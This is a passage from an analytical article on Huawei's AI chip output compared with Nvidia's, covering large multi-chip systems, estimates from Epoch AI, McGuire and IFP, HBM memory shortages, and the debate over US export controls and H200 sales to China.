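Mixture-of-experts models are a more promising use for a big machine. When operators spread the experts over more chips, each chip has fewer experts to store and run, which partly makes up for its lower speed. The chips exchange many small messages, so the speed of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. Epoch AI thinks these models could suit the SuperPoD if Huawei's software keeps most of the traffic local.

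Other companies make similar compromises. Google connects 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where the speed between any two chips depends on their positions. Nvidia plans to connect 576 chips in 2028, and could reach 1,152 with its Feynman chips.

Larger systems are also harder to keep running. If each chip, together with its share of the network, failed once every five years on average, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 25 days, CloudMatrix384 every five days, and a full Atlas 950 every five hours. Huawei's cloud service used to restart a whole cluster after a fault, but the xDeepServe team has since found ways to restart only the affected part, which a machine with thousands of chips needs to be usable.

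CloudMatrix384 is a proven way to get more performance from weaker chips. The full Atlas 950 could be one too, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show it.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Large machines use up chips quickly. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for only 39 full-size SuperPoDs. McGuire calculated that even with very high production, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix384s and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Over the same period, he expected Nvidia to make almost 300,000 rack systems.

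The next table compares McGuire's estimates for 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, with a later estimate from Epoch AI. The last column shows Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
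| McGuire, high | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

McGuire made his high estimate generous to Huawei to show that the company would remain far behind anyway. Epoch AI's chip count falls between those in his low and high estimates, and so does its result for computing power, although it measures that power in FP8 and he uses total processing performance (TPP).

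Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total consists of 430,000 910Cs, each 0.79 times as powerful as an H100 (340,000 H100-equivalents), and 1.07 million 950s, each about half as powerful as an H100 (540,000). Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and the average Nvidia chip is 6.6 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip.

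Nvidia's average is high partly because Epoch AI counts many of its new Rubin chips. A B300 is equivalent to 2.3 H100s and a Rubin to 8.8, so a mix of about one-quarter Rubins and three-quarters B300s would produce the average of 3.9. If Nvidia had made only B300s, Huawei's share would be between 6% and 7%, so Huawei is far behind with or without the Rubins, though its exact share is uncertain.

Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth. The same 1.5 million chips have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB/s, which is 6% to 8% of Nvidia's total, depending on how many Rubins Nvidia made. Huawei's output is therefore more useful for generating text than for training.

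Some lower estimates leave out part of Huawei's production. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure of 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips and puts their combined computing capacity at less than 1% of what US companies produce. That figure matches Huawei's plan for the 950PR alone, which makes up only half of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects for 2026.

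To match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output without changing its own mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips, 26 times as many as Epoch AI expects. A shortage of memory makes that impossible for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and that Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's output of computing power would be almost 200 times as large as Huawei's.

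Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11-fold by 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold. Nvidia would still be about 100 times ahead in total computing power. Huawei's slow chips could then hold it back almost as much as its lack of memory.

Releasing the 960DT earlier may not help much while fast memory is scarce. The chip should be twice as fast in FP8 as the 950DT, but it needs twice as much memory as the 144 GB version of the 950DT and three times as much as the 96 GB version. Huawei could therefore make only half or a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs from a fixed supply of memory, with no gain in total FP8 speed. It would gain more from the 960PR if that chip uses a different, more plentiful memory.

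Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under very favorable assumptions. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, and reaches about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. In another, China increases its HBM production capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

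### Where the Times's 2% comes from

In The New York Times in February 2026, Tobin cited an estimate by Tim Fist, a director at IFP, that Chinese companies would make just 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms that year. Taken literally, the estimate is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips were 2% of the foreign total, foreign firms would have to make 75 million, but Nvidia, the largest of them, makes about 6 million.

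The Times didn't explain the calculation, but Fist had published a very similar figure four months earlier, in a report on Blackwell exports that he co-wrote for IFP. The report estimated Huawei's output in 2026 at 1% to 2% of US production, measured in computing power. It counts a 910C as about a fifth of a B300.

The calculation has two parts:

- **US output:** IFP estimated that the world had 3.34 million B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 and assumed that this stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026. Nvidia would therefore make 4.34 million. Nvidia used 63% of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all US AI chips need, so IFP divided by 0.63 and got 6.89 million for all US companies.
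- **Chinese output:** IFP had two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. It took the average, 111,000, and added half as much again for other Chinese companies, which gave about 167,000.

Dividing 167,000 by 6.89 million gives 2.4%, and Huawei's share alone is 1.6%, both of which round to 2%. Fist's figure is therefore almost certainly a share of computing power, which the Times reported as a number of chips.

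The estimate now looks somewhat low. The two forecasts correspond to roughly 310,000 and 800,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends. By TPP, 1.5 million Ascends equal about 230,000 B300s, or 3.3% of IFP's US total. The same allowance for other Chinese companies would bring the Chinese figure to about 5%. The Times was right that Chinese output is very small, but "2 percent as many", taken literally, greatly understates how many chips China makes.

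### The 70-fold memory gap

Fist also told the Times that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory storage capacity in 2026 as Chinese ones. The figure matches another calculation in IFP's report, though that calculation covers only HBM.

IFP started with a TrendForce forecast that all manufacturers would ship 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million stacks, or about 0.42 billion gigabits at 24 gigabytes per stack. Other manufacturers would make the remaining 29.58 billion, 70 times as much as CXMT.

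The 70-fold figure can't apply to memory in general. The gap in ordinary DRAM is far smaller, since CXMT alone earns about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue.

The HBM gap may be more than 70 times, because IFP assumed that CXMT would make twelve-layer stacks. If the same 2.2 million stacks had eight layers and held 16 gigabytes each, the gap would be about 105 times. CXMT also seems unlikely to make 2.2 million good stacks within the year, given its slow start with HBM.

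Epoch AI's similar figure of 73 comes from a different comparison. It divides Nvidia's supply of usable HBM by the amount Huawei could get from Chinese factories, and leaves out everyone else.

### Huawei's sales in China and abroad

Huawei claims to sell more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. It has also shelved sales abroad because it doesn't have enough chips. Both are consistent with Huawei producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

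Huawei can lead the Chinese market because Nvidia can sell very little there. The US government doesn't allow Nvidia to export its best chips to China, and Chinese regulators have blocked purchases of some of the weaker ones that the US allows. If Nvidia had sold 250,000 H200s in China in 2026, Huawei would still have produced an estimated six times as many chips, with more than three times the total computing power. Huawei's lead in China is therefore poor evidence that its chips could compete with Nvidia's in an open market.

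The same shortage explains the lack of exports. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so it has little reason to send chips abroad, especially when its government wants Chinese developers to have them. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei would make in China that year. He had found no large AI chip cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

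Huawei can still serve foreign customers from inside China by renting them computing time, as it does with its 950DT cluster in the south of the country. If the shortage gets worse, it can reassign the machines to Chinese users.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H200

People on both sides of the argument over H200 sales to China cite Huawei as evidence. McGuire and IFP think Huawei's low output shows the controls are working. McGuire calculated that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the purchase would equal 3 million H100s, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

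IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that if no AI chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure is based on Blackwell chips' FP8 performance and the higher one on their FP4 performance. Unlimited H200 sales to China could reduce the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. Chinese developers could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money, which IFP expects the Chinese government to help pay.

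Critics argue that US export controls created the rival they were supposed to hold back. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Fortune, 2025), Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that the controls pushed China to build its own AI hardware. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points to Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, which had a 7 nm processor from SMIC even though the United States had cut Huawei off from US technology. Tech Policy Press reports that Huawei's own executives acknowledge that US policy contributed to the company's rise. It adds that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips now increasingly design products for Chinese ones.

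Critics and supporters of the export controls are partly arguing about different things. Huawei could have gained many of its customers because of the controls and still be unable to make enough chips for them. Critics who say the controls failed would need evidence that Huawei would be weaker today without them, even though it could then have had chips made on TSMC's newest processes and bought Samsung's newest memory. Huawei's low output isn't enough to show that the controls succeeded, because a chip industry this complex would have taken years to build under any policy.

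The effect on Huawei also depends on the type of export control. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who improve its software, as DeepSeek did when it prepared its V4 model for Ascend. Controls on chipmaking tools and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make. A government could loosen the chip ban and keep the limits on tools and memory, as the United States roughly did when it allowed sales of the H200.

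Supporters of H200 sales hope the sales will take customers away from Huawei. IFP replies that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply. The evidence from 2026 favors IFP in the short term, because Huawei's 950DT is scarce and its price has risen. Supporters of the sales have a better case in the longer term, since developers who can buy H200s have less reason to spend years improving software for Ascend. But IFP expects China to keep reserving part of its market for domestic chips whatever the United States does.

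China's government has also limited H200 sales. According to IFP, Nvidia had built about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. Later that month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China had given approval and production would restart.

That figure is for chips built by March. It doesn't show how many China had bought by then or would buy by late 2026, so it can't confirm either side's forecasts. If Chinese companies had bought all 250,000, they would have gained computing power equal to 28% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. That would still be only a twelfth of the 3 million H200s in McGuire's scenario.
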